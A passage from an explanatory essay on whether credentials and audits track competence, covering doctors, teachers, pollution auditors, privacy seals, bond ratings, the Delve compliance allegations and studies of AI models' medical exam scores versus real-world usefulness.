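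Patients whose doctors scored in the top quarter on the exam were 8.0% less likely to die within seven days than patients whose doctors scored in the bottom quarter. They were also 9.3% less likely to be readmitted in that time. About 3.5% of all patients died within seven days, so the difference in deaths was roughly three per 1,000 stays. Over 30 days, patients of the top-scoring doctors were only 3.5% less likely to die, and there was no clear difference in readmissions.

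The supervisors' ratings predicted none of these outcomes. Patients of highly rated doctors died slightly more often than those of low-rated doctors, but the difference could easily be due to chance. This is surprising, because the supervisors, unlike the examiners, had seen the trainees at work. Supervisors may be reluctant to give low marks to people they work with, and those at one hospital may rate more generously than those at another, while the exam is the same for everyone.

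The ratings may still measure something the exam misses, since a credential can track one part of a job without tracking another. The ACGME (2025), which accredits American medical training and designed the ratings, reports a study of new doctors in adult primary care. Patients reported better experiences with doctors who had higher ratings for professionalism and communication. According to Medical Xpress (2024), Gray and his co-authors also thought the ratings could help training programmes check a trainee's progress.

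Exam scores are especially useful here because a new doctor's own record includes too few deaths to detect an 8% difference in death rates. The doctors in the study averaged 66 hospital stays each, of which two or three would have ended in death within a week.

### Teachers

New York City hired more than 50,000 teachers between 1999 and 2005 but couldn't find enough who were certified. Only 46% had ordinary certification, which usually took one or two years of full-time study, and 34% had none. Most of the others were Teaching Fellows, who trained for seven weeks in the summer before they started and studied for their certificate while they taught.

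*What does certification tell us about teacher effectiveness?* (Kane, Rockoff and Staiger, 2008) compared these groups by their pupils' test scores. The table shows the gap in maths scores, in standard deviations, between each group's pupils and those of certified teachers.

| Teachers | Gap before adjustment | Gap between similar pupils, classes and schools |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertified | −0.13 | 0.00 |
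| Teaching Fellows | −0.20 | +0.01 |
| Teach for America (graduates who sign up for two years) | −0.28 | +0.02 |
| Recruited from abroad | −0.48 | −0.03 |

The gaps between certified and uncertified teachers almost disappear when their pupils are similar. The unadjusted gaps favour certified teachers largely because uncertified teachers tended to work in schools where pupils were already behind.

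The differences within each group were much larger. Pupils of the best quarter of elementary-school maths teachers did 0.33 standard deviations better than pupils of the worst quarter, enough to move an average pupil up to about the 63rd percentile. A head teacher could have learned almost nothing about where an applicant fell in that range from certification alone. Kane and colleagues therefore recommended judging teachers by their first years in the classroom.

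The study measured only maths and reading scores, and the only uncertified people it covered were those whom schools had chosen to hire. It therefore can't show what would happen if anyone were allowed to teach.

Many states have also made new teachers pass a standardised test. *Does teacher testing raise teacher quality?* (Angrist and Guryan, 2007) used national surveys from three school years between 1987 and 2000 to study the effects of these tests. *Teacher Certification Raises Salaries but not Quality* (NBER, 2003), a summary of an earlier version of the research, reports that testing raised teachers' pay by 3 to 5%. But new teachers were no more likely to come from selective colleges or to teach a subject they had studied. The tests also seem to have reduced the share of new teachers who were Hispanic.

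This is weaker evidence against the tests than it appears, because Angrist and Guryan measured teachers' quality by their education. Kane and colleagues found that Teaching Fellows from more selective colleges did not get better results from their pupils. The tests could have improved or worsened teaching without changing which colleges teachers came from.

Angrist and Guryan also explain how a test could lower teacher quality. Able people have the best alternatives to teaching, so they may be the first to decide that the test isn't worth the trouble. As an invented example, suppose that teaching pays $50,000 and that the people willing to teach could earn between $30,000 and $50,000 elsewhere, spread evenly, with abler people earning more. Their average outside wage is $40,000. A perfect test that excluded everyone below $34,000 would raise the average to $42,000. But if preparing for the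 test cost each applicant the equivalent of $6,000, anyone who could earn more than $44,000 elsewhere would stay away. The average would then be $39,000, lower than the $40,000 with no test.

Real tests also turn away some good applicants and let in some weak ones. Whether a test raises quality overall depends on how these effects balance. The Archbridge Institute, an American think tank, found that tougher tests reduced the number of people who trained as teachers and got a licence, but found little evidence that pupils did better.

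### Plumbers, painters and electricians

*Consumer Protection in an Online World* (Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues, 2020) studied a website where customers ask for quotes for jobs in the home. Professionals can send the site proof of a licence, and a badge appears next to their name once the site has checked it, typically about six days later. The study compared professionals' chances of winning a job just before and just after the badge appeared, and found no significant change. But the chance rose by 2.8 percentage points after a professional's first review, on a site where about 7% of bids succeeded.

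Farronato and colleagues also surveyed 5,219 people who had recently hired someone for home improvements. Half mentioned price among their main reasons for choosing that person, and fewer than 1% mentioned a licence.

Customers' lack of interest doesn't show that licensed plumbers are no better than unlicensed ones. Some customers may assume that the law already keeps out bad plumbers, and 53% of those surveyed supported licensing. So the researchers also compared states with stricter and looser rules for the same occupation. Where the rules were one standard deviation stricter, customers received about 2% fewer quotes and paid about 3% more. They were no more likely to give a five-star review or to use the site again.

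Reviews reflect only what customers notice. An electrician who leaves a dangerous connection behind a wall may still get five stars, and Farronato and colleagues accept that their data could miss hidden dangers and rare but serious mistakes. Their evidence against strict licensing is therefore stronger for painting than for wiring. In the published version of the study, Farronato and colleagues (2024) report some evidence that customers treat licences and reviews as substitutes. That makes sense for a paint job, but reviews are a poor substitute for an inspection of wiring that could start a fire.

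### What the test measures

The midwives' licence probably worked because it covered a few life-saving habits that many midwives lacked, such as keeping their hands clean and knowing when to call a doctor. Nobody has a similarly short list for teaching. Angrist and Guryan report that one widely used test strongly favoured applicants from schools of education, although these students were academically weak. They suspect that such tests partly measure things that don't help anyone teach.

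A test closer to the work may track competence better. Experienced American teachers can apply for a voluntary certificate from the National Board for Professional Teaching Standards. They submit a video of a lesson and samples of pupils' written work with the feedback they gave, and answer essay questions. Kane and colleagues cite research suggesting that teachers with this certificate are more effective than comparable teachers without it, though the differences are small.

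A test doesn't have to resemble the job, however. The doctors' exam took place without patients and still predicted deaths better than the judgement of people who had watched the doctors work. It probably tested knowledge that doctors need to choose a treatment, and it tested everyone in the same way. A test that resembles the work is useful only if examiners can mark it consistently.

Even a good test can stop working once applicants learn how to pass it. Suppose 50 of 100 applicants are competent, and the test passes 90% of them and 30% of the others. Then 45 competent people and 15 others get the certificate, so 75% of holders are competent. Now suppose a coaching company starts teaching applicants to recognise the usual questions. The coaching doesn't make anyone better at the job, but the test now passes 70% of the applicants who aren't competent, and the share of holders who are competent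 falls to 56%.

| | Competent holders | Other holders | Share of holders who are competent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original test | 45 | 15 | 75% |
| After coaching for the test | 45 | 35 | 56% |
| After teaching that works | 63 | 9 | 88% |

After the coaching, picking a certified applicant is barely better than picking at random from all applicants, half of whom are competent. An employer who still relies on the old figure of 75% will trust the certificate far too much.

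The last row of the table shows the result if the company had instead taught 20 of the weaker applicants to do the job properly. The test would then pass 90% of the 70 competent applicants and 30% of the other 30. The number of certificates rises from 60 in both cases, to 80 with coaching and 72 with real teaching, so a certifier that looked only at its pass rate couldn't tell whether standards had risen or fallen. The same doubt applies to AI systems that pass professional exams, since developers can train them on similar questions.

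### What happens after the exam

A certifier can tell coaching from real learning by checking how the people it certifies perform at work. This is possible where outcomes are common and easy to count, such as hospital deaths or pupils' test scores, but much harder where failures are rare or hidden.

Outcomes are also easier to measure for a whole profession than for one person. Researchers could judge the exam using data from 455,120 hospital stays, but 66 stays are too few for a patient to judge one doctor. Teachers are an intermediate case. The estimates of Kane and colleagues imply that a little under two-fifths of the variation between elementary maths classes reflected lasting differences between teachers, so one year's results are a rough guide and several years' results are a better one. An AI certifier could similarly collect failure reports from hundreds of customers and check whether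 developers that did well on its tests had fewer failures. This application to AI does not appear in any of these studies.

Outcome measures can also be distorted. Kane and colleagues warned that teachers might narrow what they taught or cheat if schools attached high stakes to pupils' scores. A certifier would do better to check its test against outcomes than to make those outcomes another target.

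The information a certificate gives can also go out of date. In New York, pupils of first-year uncertified teachers scored about 0.02 standard deviations lower in maths than pupils of certified beginners, but the gap had gone by the teachers' third year. The change could be chance, though we would expect it if uncertified teachers caught up by learning on the job. Knowledge can become obsolete too. A doctor who qualified in 1870 probably learned little about antiseptic methods, but the diploma would have looked just as impressive in 1900.

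Renewal should help with this if it requires a new assessment and not just a fee. In 2010, Washington State introduced a licence test for teachers who had recently earned tenure, and normally gave them five years to pass it. Cowan and Goldhaber (2018) studied the test and noted that there was relatively little evidence on how such requirements affect who stays in teaching. None of the studies of midwives, doctors, teachers or home services compared renewable credentials with permanent ones, so the case for renewal rests mainly on reasoning.

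The same is true of the power to take a credential away, although the evidence on midwives is suggestive. New York City's inspectors could examine a midwife's home and equipment at any time, and licensing saved more lives in urban areas, where enforcement was stricter. If a licence brings higher pay and an inspector can remove it, the holder has a lot to lose by working badly, but only if somebody looks for bad work and is willing to act on it.

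Neither renewal nor the threat of removal addresses differences in competence among those who pass. Doctors who barely pass and doctors with top scores are all board certified, although the scores help predict whether a doctor's patients will survive the week. Certified teachers in New York varied in competence about as much as uncertified ones. Certifiers could publish scores as well as passes, but in Lizzeri's model, a certifier that charges sellers a flat fee can earn more by revealing only that they passed.

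## What happens when the certified party pays the certifier?

The certifier in Lizzeri's model withholds information but never lies. A real certifier may also be tempted to pass clients that ought to fail, because a client that gets a bad report can hire someone else next year. Professional pride and the fear of scandal discourage this. Finding out which influence is stronger requires measuring the truth separately and comparing it with the auditor's report. Researchers in the Indian state of Gujarat did this for factory pollution, and they also changed who chose and paid the auditors.

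### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996, factories in Gujarat that are likely to pollute heavily have had to send the state regulator a yearly environmental audit. Each factory hires and pays an auditor, who visits three times a year and measures pollutants in its waste water and chimney gases. The rules were strict on paper. Auditors needed recertification every two years, no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed false reports could lose the right to work as an auditor.

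*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of factory in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees. At those prices, many auditors can't have taken all the measurements they reported.

Working with the regulator, Duflo and colleagues ran a two-year experiment on all 473 factories that had to submit these audits in two industrial regions. They left about half of the factories, chosen at random, under the old system. For the rest they made four changes:

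- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges returned without warning to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew that these "back-checks" happened but not where.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings best matched the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter earned 40,000 and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

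Near the end, the colleges repeated readings at some of the factories under the old system so the researchers could see how honest ordinary audits were. Auditors had reported 7% of these factories as over the legal limit for particulates, the dust and soot from boiler chimneys, but the colleges found 59% over it. The auditors had placed 73% of factories in a narrow band just below the limit, where a reading complies with the law and still looks plausible. The colleges found 19% in that band.

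Across all pollutants, 29% of readings under the old system falsely showed a factory within the limit. The new system cut false reports by about 80%, but auditors still put 39% of particulate readings in the narrow band, compared with 14% in the back-checks.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and the same firm reported higher pollution at factories where the pool paid it. Firms that had been writing false reports wrote more accurate ones when their income no longer depended on pleasing the factory, so the improvement didn't come from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

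About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories in the new system, mainly because their waste water was cleaner. But the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the reductions came from the dirtiest factories, where the regulator was most likely to act on an honest report. It threatened to close the factory or ordered its electricity cut off in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was up to one and a half times the limit.

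The size of the reduction depends partly on a few very dirty factories in the old system. When the researchers capped the most extreme 1% of readings, the estimate fell from 0.21 to 0.11. They thought the extreme readings were genuine, because other samples from the same factories were also far above average.

The four changes came as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed, though two findings offer clues. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, and auditors who had recently had a back-check became more accurate even at factories that still paid them directly. Duflo and colleagues also argue that the changes depend on each other. With higher pay alone, an auditor could keep the money without doing more work, or hand part of it back to the factory. With back-checks alone, a reputation for leniency would still help an auditor get rehired. Random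 assignment doesn't help much if the fee is too low to pay for the measurements.

They put the cost of the reform at about $1,300 per factory and the benefits at $7,300, but called both figures tentative. They also warned that the effect might weaken over time, for example if back-checkers began to collude with auditors.

### A privacy seal that attracted the wrong websites

A lenient certifier can also affect who applies. In the 2000s, TRUSTe sold privacy seals that websites displayed to reassure visitors. In *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness*, Edelman checked more than 500,000 popular websites against ratings from SiteAdvisor, a service that warned people about dangerous sites. According to SiteAdvisor's data, 5.4% of the sites with a TRUSTe seal were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the others. The difference remained after Edelman controlled for site popularity and type.

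Edelman's explanation is a version of Akerlof's problem. A seal is worth little to a famous shop that visitors already trust, but an obscure site with something to hide may gain a lot from one. If the certifier barely checks applicants, the seal costs both sites about the same. It then fails Spence's condition for an informative signal, and the site with something to hide is more likely to apply.

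TRUSTe (2006) rejected the study, replying that an average of 12% of applicants failed and that every certified site had to change something before it got the seal. Its standards covered what sites did with personal information and whether users had an informed choice about it. SiteAdvisor also looked for dangers such as harmful downloads, so a site could meet TRUSTe's standards and still get a bad rating from SiteAdvisor. TRUSTe added that two of the companies Edelman had singled out no longer held its seal. Edelman (2006) agreed, but had chosen the examples from the sites TRUSTe certified in January of that year. Edelman also disclosed serving on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

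The seal was no reason to trust a site, but it didn't mark one as dangerous either, since nearly 95% of the certified sites were not on SiteAdvisor's bad list. Payment by the certified sites can't fully explain the seal's failure, because BBBOnline, a rival seal with somewhat stricter requirements, also charged its members. Edelman's *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* did not find the same problem there.

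### Bond ratings before and after 1974

A company that borrows by issuing bonds usually has a rating agency grade them by how likely the company is to repay. Investors used to pay for the ratings. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, studied what happened when Standard & Poor's (S&P) began charging the issuers in 1974. They note that its rival Moody's had made the same change four years earlier, so for four years both agencies graded the same bonds but only Moody's charged the issuers.

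While investors paid S&P and issuers paid Moody's, S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's. After S&P also began charging issuers, its ratings rose to match Moody's. They rose only for bonds where the conflict of interest was greater, because S&P could expect higher fees or because the borrower was weaker. If S&P had just become more optimistic about the economy, it should have raised its other ratings too.

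Higher ratings aren't necessarily less accurate, however. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) covers the same switch and finds that agencies paid by issuers became relatively better and faster at predicting which bonds would default. A likely reason is that companies that pay for their ratings are more willing to show analysts their private accounts. If S&P had rated bonds too low before 1974 because it lacked information, some of the increase was a correction. AI auditors also need cooperation, since a developer may show its internal test results to an auditor it hired but not to one its customers hired.

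Ratings can also be biased when the people who rely on them pay for them. An investor who already owns a bond wants a high rating, and one who hopes to buy it wants a low one. *CLS Blue Sky Blog's Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) summarises research in which the client's position biased participants' ratings, though less so when the rated company had sophisticated investors who might notice. Lucas (2023), in *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings*, accepts that issuers shop for the highest rating and that agencies inflate ratings to win their business. But Lucas argues that removing this temptation would not by itself make ratings more accurate, since agencies may still do careless work.

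### Breast implants and the duty to look

Courts have had to decide how thoroughly a paid certifier must inspect. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. European law required an outside body to assess the company's quality system, and PIP hired TÜV Rheinland, a German certifier. TÜV visited eight times between 1998 and 2008, always by appointment. It did not test the implants or look at PIP's business records. French health inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010, and PIP's founder admitted that he had ordered staff to hide it from TÜV.

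Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had her implants removed, sued TÜV for €40,000. She argued that checking PIP's invoices and delivery notes would have revealed the wrong silicone. In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the EU Court of Justice ruled that a certifier had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records. But if it had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements, it had to take all the steps necessary to find out. The Court said that certifiers' work was meant to protect patients, but that national law determined when patients could claim compensation.

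The national courts reached different results. Germany's highest civil court dismissed Schmitt's claim later in 2017. In France, the Aix-en-Provence appeal court had cleared TÜV in 2015, but the highest civil court overturned that decision in 2018, and the Paris appeal court held TÜV negligent in 2021.

The PIP case shows how little a certifier could examine and still meet its general duties under EU law. The EU changed those duties in 2017, and certifiers of medical devices must now make an unannounced visit at least once every five years. The case doesn't prove that TÜV was lenient to keep PIP as a paying client, because PIP deceived it.

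### Delve and the security reports

Many AI companies already rely on the SOC 2 report, a credential their customers demand. To get one, a company hires a licensed accounting firm to examine how it protects data. Delve, an American start-up founded in 2023, sold software to prepare companies for SOC 2 and similar audits, and advertised that the process took days instead of months. *Inc.*'s *The Delve Scandal* puts Delve's valuation at $300 million.

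In December 2025, hundreds of Delve's clients got an anonymous email. According to the sender, a publicly accessible Delve spreadsheet had exposed their confidential audit reports, and the reports were fraudulent. In March 2026 an anonymous writer who claimed to work for one of those clients published a long analysis of the leaked material. The writer, DeepDelver (2026), in *Delve*, made these main allegations:

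- Delve wrote the auditors' tests and conclusions before any auditor had independently reviewed the evidence.
- Over the previous six months, more than 99% of clients had gone through two audit firms, which approved the reports without real checks.
- The software supplied minutes of board meetings that had never taken place, along with ready-made risk assessments and security exercises.
- Clients could publish a web page listing their security measures before they had done any of the work.

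DeepDelver also described buying the service. Delve first asked for $15,000, then came down to $6,000 when the client mentioned a competitor, and added a second certification and a 200-hour security test. The client knew that Delve's standard policies were inaccurate but adopted them because nobody had time to rewrite them. If this account is true, the client got the report it needed to win business while its own customers took the risk, so it was not simply a victim. The price resembles those in Gujarat, where factories paid less for an audit than an honest one cost.

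In *Delve's Response to Misleading Claims*, the company denies the central charge. It says that it issues no reports, that independent licensed auditors test the controls and write the final opinions, and that clients can bring their own auditor. It describes the board minutes and policies as templates for clients to correct, and attributes the similar wording of reports to common standards.

Some of the evidence is open to both readings. *WeMoral's Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker* reports that 493 of 494 leaked reports were nearly identical, down to the same typing error. A shared template would explain the error, but identical findings are harder to explain. ComplianceHub.Wiki describes 259 reports in which the auditor was "unable to test" the same categories of controls. An auditor can properly write this when a company has had no security incident to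 respond to, and many young start-ups will have had none, so ComplianceHub.Wiki goes too far in calling the chance of this happening naturally effectively zero. It would still be surprising if all 259 companies were alike in every category.

Delve's own description of the process also places the draft report before the auditor's independent tests, without making clear what the draft contained. That order would be harmless if the draft only described the client's systems, which the client is supposed to do, but not if it already contained the auditor's conclusions.

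Delve later changed its tone. In *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, Kaushik, the chief executive, apologised to customers and wrote that the company had grown quickly and fallen short of its own standards. Kaushik announced that Delve was removing audit firms that didn't meet its standards, had stopped all automation involved in auditors' work, and would offer customers free new audits. These steps suggest weaknesses but are not an admission of fraud. Kaushik also accused the critics of inventing claims and taking data out of context, and said that an attacker had bought Delve's service under false pretences to steal the documents. Stolen documents can still be genuine, so a theft would not settle whether the reports were sound.

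Y Combinator, an early investor in Delve, had parted ways with the company by 4 April 2026, according to Observatorio Global's summary of a TechCrunch report. Captain Compliance's *The Delve Scandal* quotes what it describes as a leaked message in which Y Combinator's head wrote that trust had broken down. Inc. reports that clients including Lovable and Wispr Flow announced moves to rival platforms. DevelopmentCorporate's *The Delve Whistleblower Files* (2026) reports that a Delve employee gave DeepDelver more internal material on 28 March, while WeMoral notes that no insider has come forward by name.

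WeMoral mentions a class action, but the one that *Captain Compliance's Sued, Breached, and Betrayed* names is against Mercor, a data supplier that suffered a breach, not Delve. That suit, filed in California on 1 April 2026, accuses Mercor of failing to take basic security precautions. None of these accounts reports a finding by a court or regulator that Delve or its auditors fabricated anything, so the charge of fraud remains an allegation.

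### What the breach at LiteLLM proves

On 24 March 2026, within a week of DeepDelver's article, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, a program that gives software developers access to more than 100 AI models. The versions were designed to steal passwords and cloud account keys. They were available for about 40 minutes, according to TechInformed, and people download LiteLLM millions of times a day. LiteLLM's website advertised SOC 2 and ISO 27001 credentials that Delve had handled, as Apostol reports in *Delve Provided Certifications for LiteLLM Before Malware Breach*.

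The attackers got in through Trivy, a security scanner that another company maintains and that LiteLLM used to check its own software. Apostol points out that standard compliance audits don't in themselves prevent this kind of attack. A company can have every control that its auditor described and still be breached, so the breach doesn't prove that the credentials were worthless.

The breach exposed weaknesses at LiteLLM itself. The company acknowledged that it had kept permanent release passwords where the Trivy scanner could reach them, shared one computing environment too widely, and not locked Trivy to a specific version. A careful auditor might have questioned some of this. To decide whether the credentials were false, an investigator would need to know which controls the auditor claimed to have tested and whether they were in place at the time.

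A single breach should therefore change a customer's opinion somewhat. Suppose 2% of companies with sound security reports have a serious breach each year, compared with 6% of companies with worthless ones. A customer who thought there was a 10% chance that a supplier's report was worthless should raise that estimate to 25% after a breach. That is a good reason to ask for the evidence behind the report, but the report is still probably sound. Comparing breach rates across hundreds of Delve's clients and similar companies would be much more informative, as Edelman compared thousands of websites.

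LiteLLM decided to get its credentials again with help from Vanta, a competitor of Delve. It said it was looking for independent auditors, whom it will presumably choose and pay itself.

### What the remedies cost

Random assignment takes away the client's power to reward a lenient auditor, but the auditor may not know the client or its technology. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where it takes time to learn a client's books. A frontier AI developer would also object to an auditor who had recently worked for a competitor, and few firms may be able to do the work. If there are only three, and all of them hope to sell the developer other services, choosing one at random is only a modest safeguard.

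Paying auditors from a central pool stops the client from bargaining over the price or withholding payment, but someone then has to collect the money and set the fee. Auditors will skip work if the fee is too low, and clients will overpay if it is too high. Gujarat's pool paid auditors almost twice the old market price, though auditors had often collected the old price without taking measurements.

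The cost of back-checks rises roughly in proportion to their number. An audit of a frontier AI system might cost $450,000, the middle of the range that Brundage and colleagues give for their lowest level of assurance. Repeating one audit in five would then add an average of $90,000 to the cost of each. The second auditor would also need the same model with the same settings, because otherwise a disagreement between the two audits might only reflect an update to the model.

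The expected penalty from a back-check must also exceed what an auditor gains by lying. Suppose an honest report would lose the auditor a client worth $200,000 in future profit. With a one-in-five chance of a back-check that always exposes a false report, the penalty must exceed $1 million to deter the lie. If the client can't choose its auditor, the auditor has less profit to lose, so a much smaller penalty is enough. This is one reason the parts of the Gujarat reform worked better together.

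Liability makes the certifier pay when its mistakes hurt someone. It needs no lottery or pool, but it can be slow and uncertain. In the PIP litigation, French courts were still disagreeing about TÜV's responsibility years after the fraud came to light. Certifiers will charge more to cover the risk, turn away the clients that most need scrutiny, or fill their reports with reservations. A small audit firm also can't pay the damages from a very large disaster.

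Under compulsory rotation, clients must change auditors every few years, before the two get too close. Each new auditor has to learn the business at the client's expense. Gujarat already limited an audit firm to three years at a factory, but false reports were still common because the factory chose the next firm. Three former heads of the US Securities and Exchange Commission supported compulsory rotation for company auditors when Congress was writing the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, but it was not adopted.

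That Act did restrict the other services that auditors may sell to the companies they audit. Money and Banking's *Credit ratings and conflicts of interest* judges that this seems to be working, and contrasts auditors with rating agencies such as Moody's, which in 2015 earned $2.3 billion from ratings and another $1.2 billion from other services. The restriction means a client has to pay one firm for advice and another for the audit, even if both need the same information. A similar restriction in AI would stop a company from writing a developer's risk assessments and then certifying them.

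### Which remedies AI schemes use

The main AI schemes still let the developer choose and pay.

| Scheme | Who chooses the assessor | Who pays | Main safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 certification | The developer | The developer | Accreditation bodies assess certifiers and watch some of their audits |
| EU AI Act, where a third party must assess the system | Usually the developer, from a list of approved bodies | The developer | Government approval; assessors must have liability cover |
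| AIUC-1 | The developer | The developer | A link to insurance |

None of the three uses random assignment or pooled fees. When an accreditation body watches an ISO audit, the certifier knows it is being observed, so this is a weaker test than the unannounced visits in Gujarat. AIUC-1's link to insurance could give an insurer a reason to be strict, as Weil argues, as long as the insurer bears the losses when a certified system fails. An insurer that earns commission on policies and passes the losses to others would have the same reason to be lenient as any other certifier.

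Stronger remedies are mostly still proposals. Under Brundage and colleagues' plan, for example, someone other than the developer would pay for the deeper audits. Under the FRONTIER Act, developers would still hire their own verification organisations, with government licensing of those organisations as the check on leniency. That is close to the old system in Gujarat, where auditors also needed official approval and could lose it.

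Nobody has tried Gujarat's reform on AI audits, so we can only infer whether it would work there. There are too few frontier developers for a convincing experiment. ISO/IEC 42001 certification is a better place to start because it is open to companies of any size. An accreditation body could pick some certified companies at random, send a second team without warning to repeat part of the audit, and publish how often the two teams disagreed.

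## Can an AI system or its developer be examined?

The engineers who checked Gujarat's pollution auditors could measure the dust from the same chimney again, but an honest AI auditor first has to find something worth measuring. Exams are the obvious choice because they already help us judge doctors and lawyers, and language models have been passing them for years. GPT-4 passed a simulated American bar exam in 2023, and *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice* notes that it also passed several medical licensing exams.

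Passing an exam may mean less for a model than for a person, because a person who passes usually has other abilities the exam doesn't test. A new doctor, for example, has spent years talking to patients. That may be one reason scores on the American internal medicine exam predict deaths among a doctor's patients, even though the exam involves no patients. A model can know the textbook without being good at questioning a patient, so someone has to test that separately.

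### What happened when people used the models

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, ran such a test with 1,298 adults in the UK between August and October 2024. Each participant read about one or two of ten everyday medical problems, then had to choose a level of care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions that might be responsible. Three doctors had agreed on the right level of care for each problem, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

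Most participants discussed the problem with one of three language models: GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, usually a search engine or a site they trusted, such as the National Health Service's. The researchers also gave the full descriptions directly to the models.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
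| Models alone (average) | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People in the control group chose the right level of care about as often as people with a model, but did better at naming medical conditions, with odds of success 1.76 times as high.

The models' knowledge only partly reached users. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out important information. Across all the conversations, each model mentioned a relevant condition only about two-thirds to three-quarters of the time. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, about a third of them correct, and the conditions users picked were correct only slightly more often. Two users described a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down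 in a dark room.

An exam would not have revealed this. Bean and colleagues also gave the models 236 multiple-choice questions on the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark built from medical licensing exams. In several cases, a model scored over 80% on the questions about a problem while fewer than 20% of the people using it got that problem right. Exam scores were largely uncorrelated with users' results, but with three models and ten problems, the study had only 30 comparisons and could have missed a weak correlation.

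Replacing the participants with a language model that played the patient didn't solve the problem either. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did, and they did poorly on different cases than real people.

Nobody in the study was ill, and someone in real pain might describe it more carefully or less carefully. Still, a certifier that tested only the models would have approved a product that helped its users no more than a search engine did.

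### Evidence from newer models

All three of those models are now old. According to The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), OpenAI replied that it had phased out the version in the study and, citing internal data, said its current models were much better at health questions. But the older models already did well on their own, so a better model doesn't necessarily mean better results for its users.

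Repeating the experiment with current models is the direct way to find out. A Chinese trial with 6,360 participants, listed by Veeva, has a similar design. It compares people using a language model with people using a search engine. According to the listing on Syfrah, participants first answer questions about a written case unaided, so the researchers can see whether the help changes their answers.

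*SymptomAI* (2026) randomly assigned real users to five versions of a chatbot that assesses symptoms. The versions instructed to ask follow-up questions were more accurate than the one that let users decide what to mention. Accuracy was 77.5% when the questions came from doctors' standard list and 72.1% when the chatbot chose its own, a gap that could be due to chance. So having the chatbot interview the patient remedies at least part of the problem that the Oxford team found.

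However, models can answer less well as a conversation goes on. *ThReadMed-QA* (Munnangi, 2026) collected 2,437 real exchanges between patients and doctors on an internet forum and tested five models on the patients' questions. GPT-5 scored 75.2 out of 100 on the first question but 16.2 points lower by the third. A wrong answer also made another wrong answer 1.9 to 6.1 times as likely, depending on the model.

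The study closest to ordinary medical use is *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), in which 98 patients at a Boston clinic talked to a Google chatbot in the days before an appointment. Doctors watched every conversation. They never had to stop one for any of the safety reasons set in advance, though they corrected or added to as many as six conversations, according to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026). Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs* reports that the chatbot's suggestions included the confirmed diagnosis in more than half of cases.

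These results are encouraging but are only weak evidence of safety. Even if one conversation in 33 needed stopping, there would be about a 5% chance that none of the 98 would. The study also had no comparison group, and Google's parent company paid for it.

### Why scores drift from competence

Developers train models on huge amounts of internet text, which often includes the questions and answers of published tests. Suppose a model can answer 70% of the questions on a 200-question test without having seen them before. If 60 of the questions were in its training data and it has memorised the answers, it will get all 60 right along with 98 of the other 140, and score 79%. Bean and colleagues avoided this by writing new medical problems.

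A certifier can also keep its questions secret, but then outsiders can't check whether the questions are any good. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that models can become too closely fitted to the format and subjects that are popular on a particular leaderboard. A developer can fit a model this way without seeing any of the questions in advance, so secrecy is only a partial defence.

Developers can also choose which results to publish. On the website Chatbot Arena, people vote for the better of two answers from anonymous models, and the votes determine a public ranking. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that the site let a few favoured companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the one they chose. In the paper's simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points. On the usual scale for such rankings, a model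 with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of its comparisons. The researchers also gained points this way with their own models on the real site, even when the versions were identical or nearly so.

This is the same problem as when a developer applies to three auditors and shows customers only the favourable report, and a public register of attempts would help here too.

A third difficulty is that a test may not measure what its name suggests. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health to the public in January 2026. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy et al., 2026) reports that, when given 60 written cases under varying conditions, the service recommended too little urgency in 52% of emergencies.

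Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026), in *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*, suspected that the test format was partly responsible for the triage failures. The original test made the model answer A, B, C or D and didn't let it ask questions. The researchers gave five models an asthma emergency 25 times in each format. GPT-5.2 got it right 4 times when it had to choose a letter and all 25 times when it could answer in its own words. Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 0 to 25. Two Claude models were right every time in both formats.

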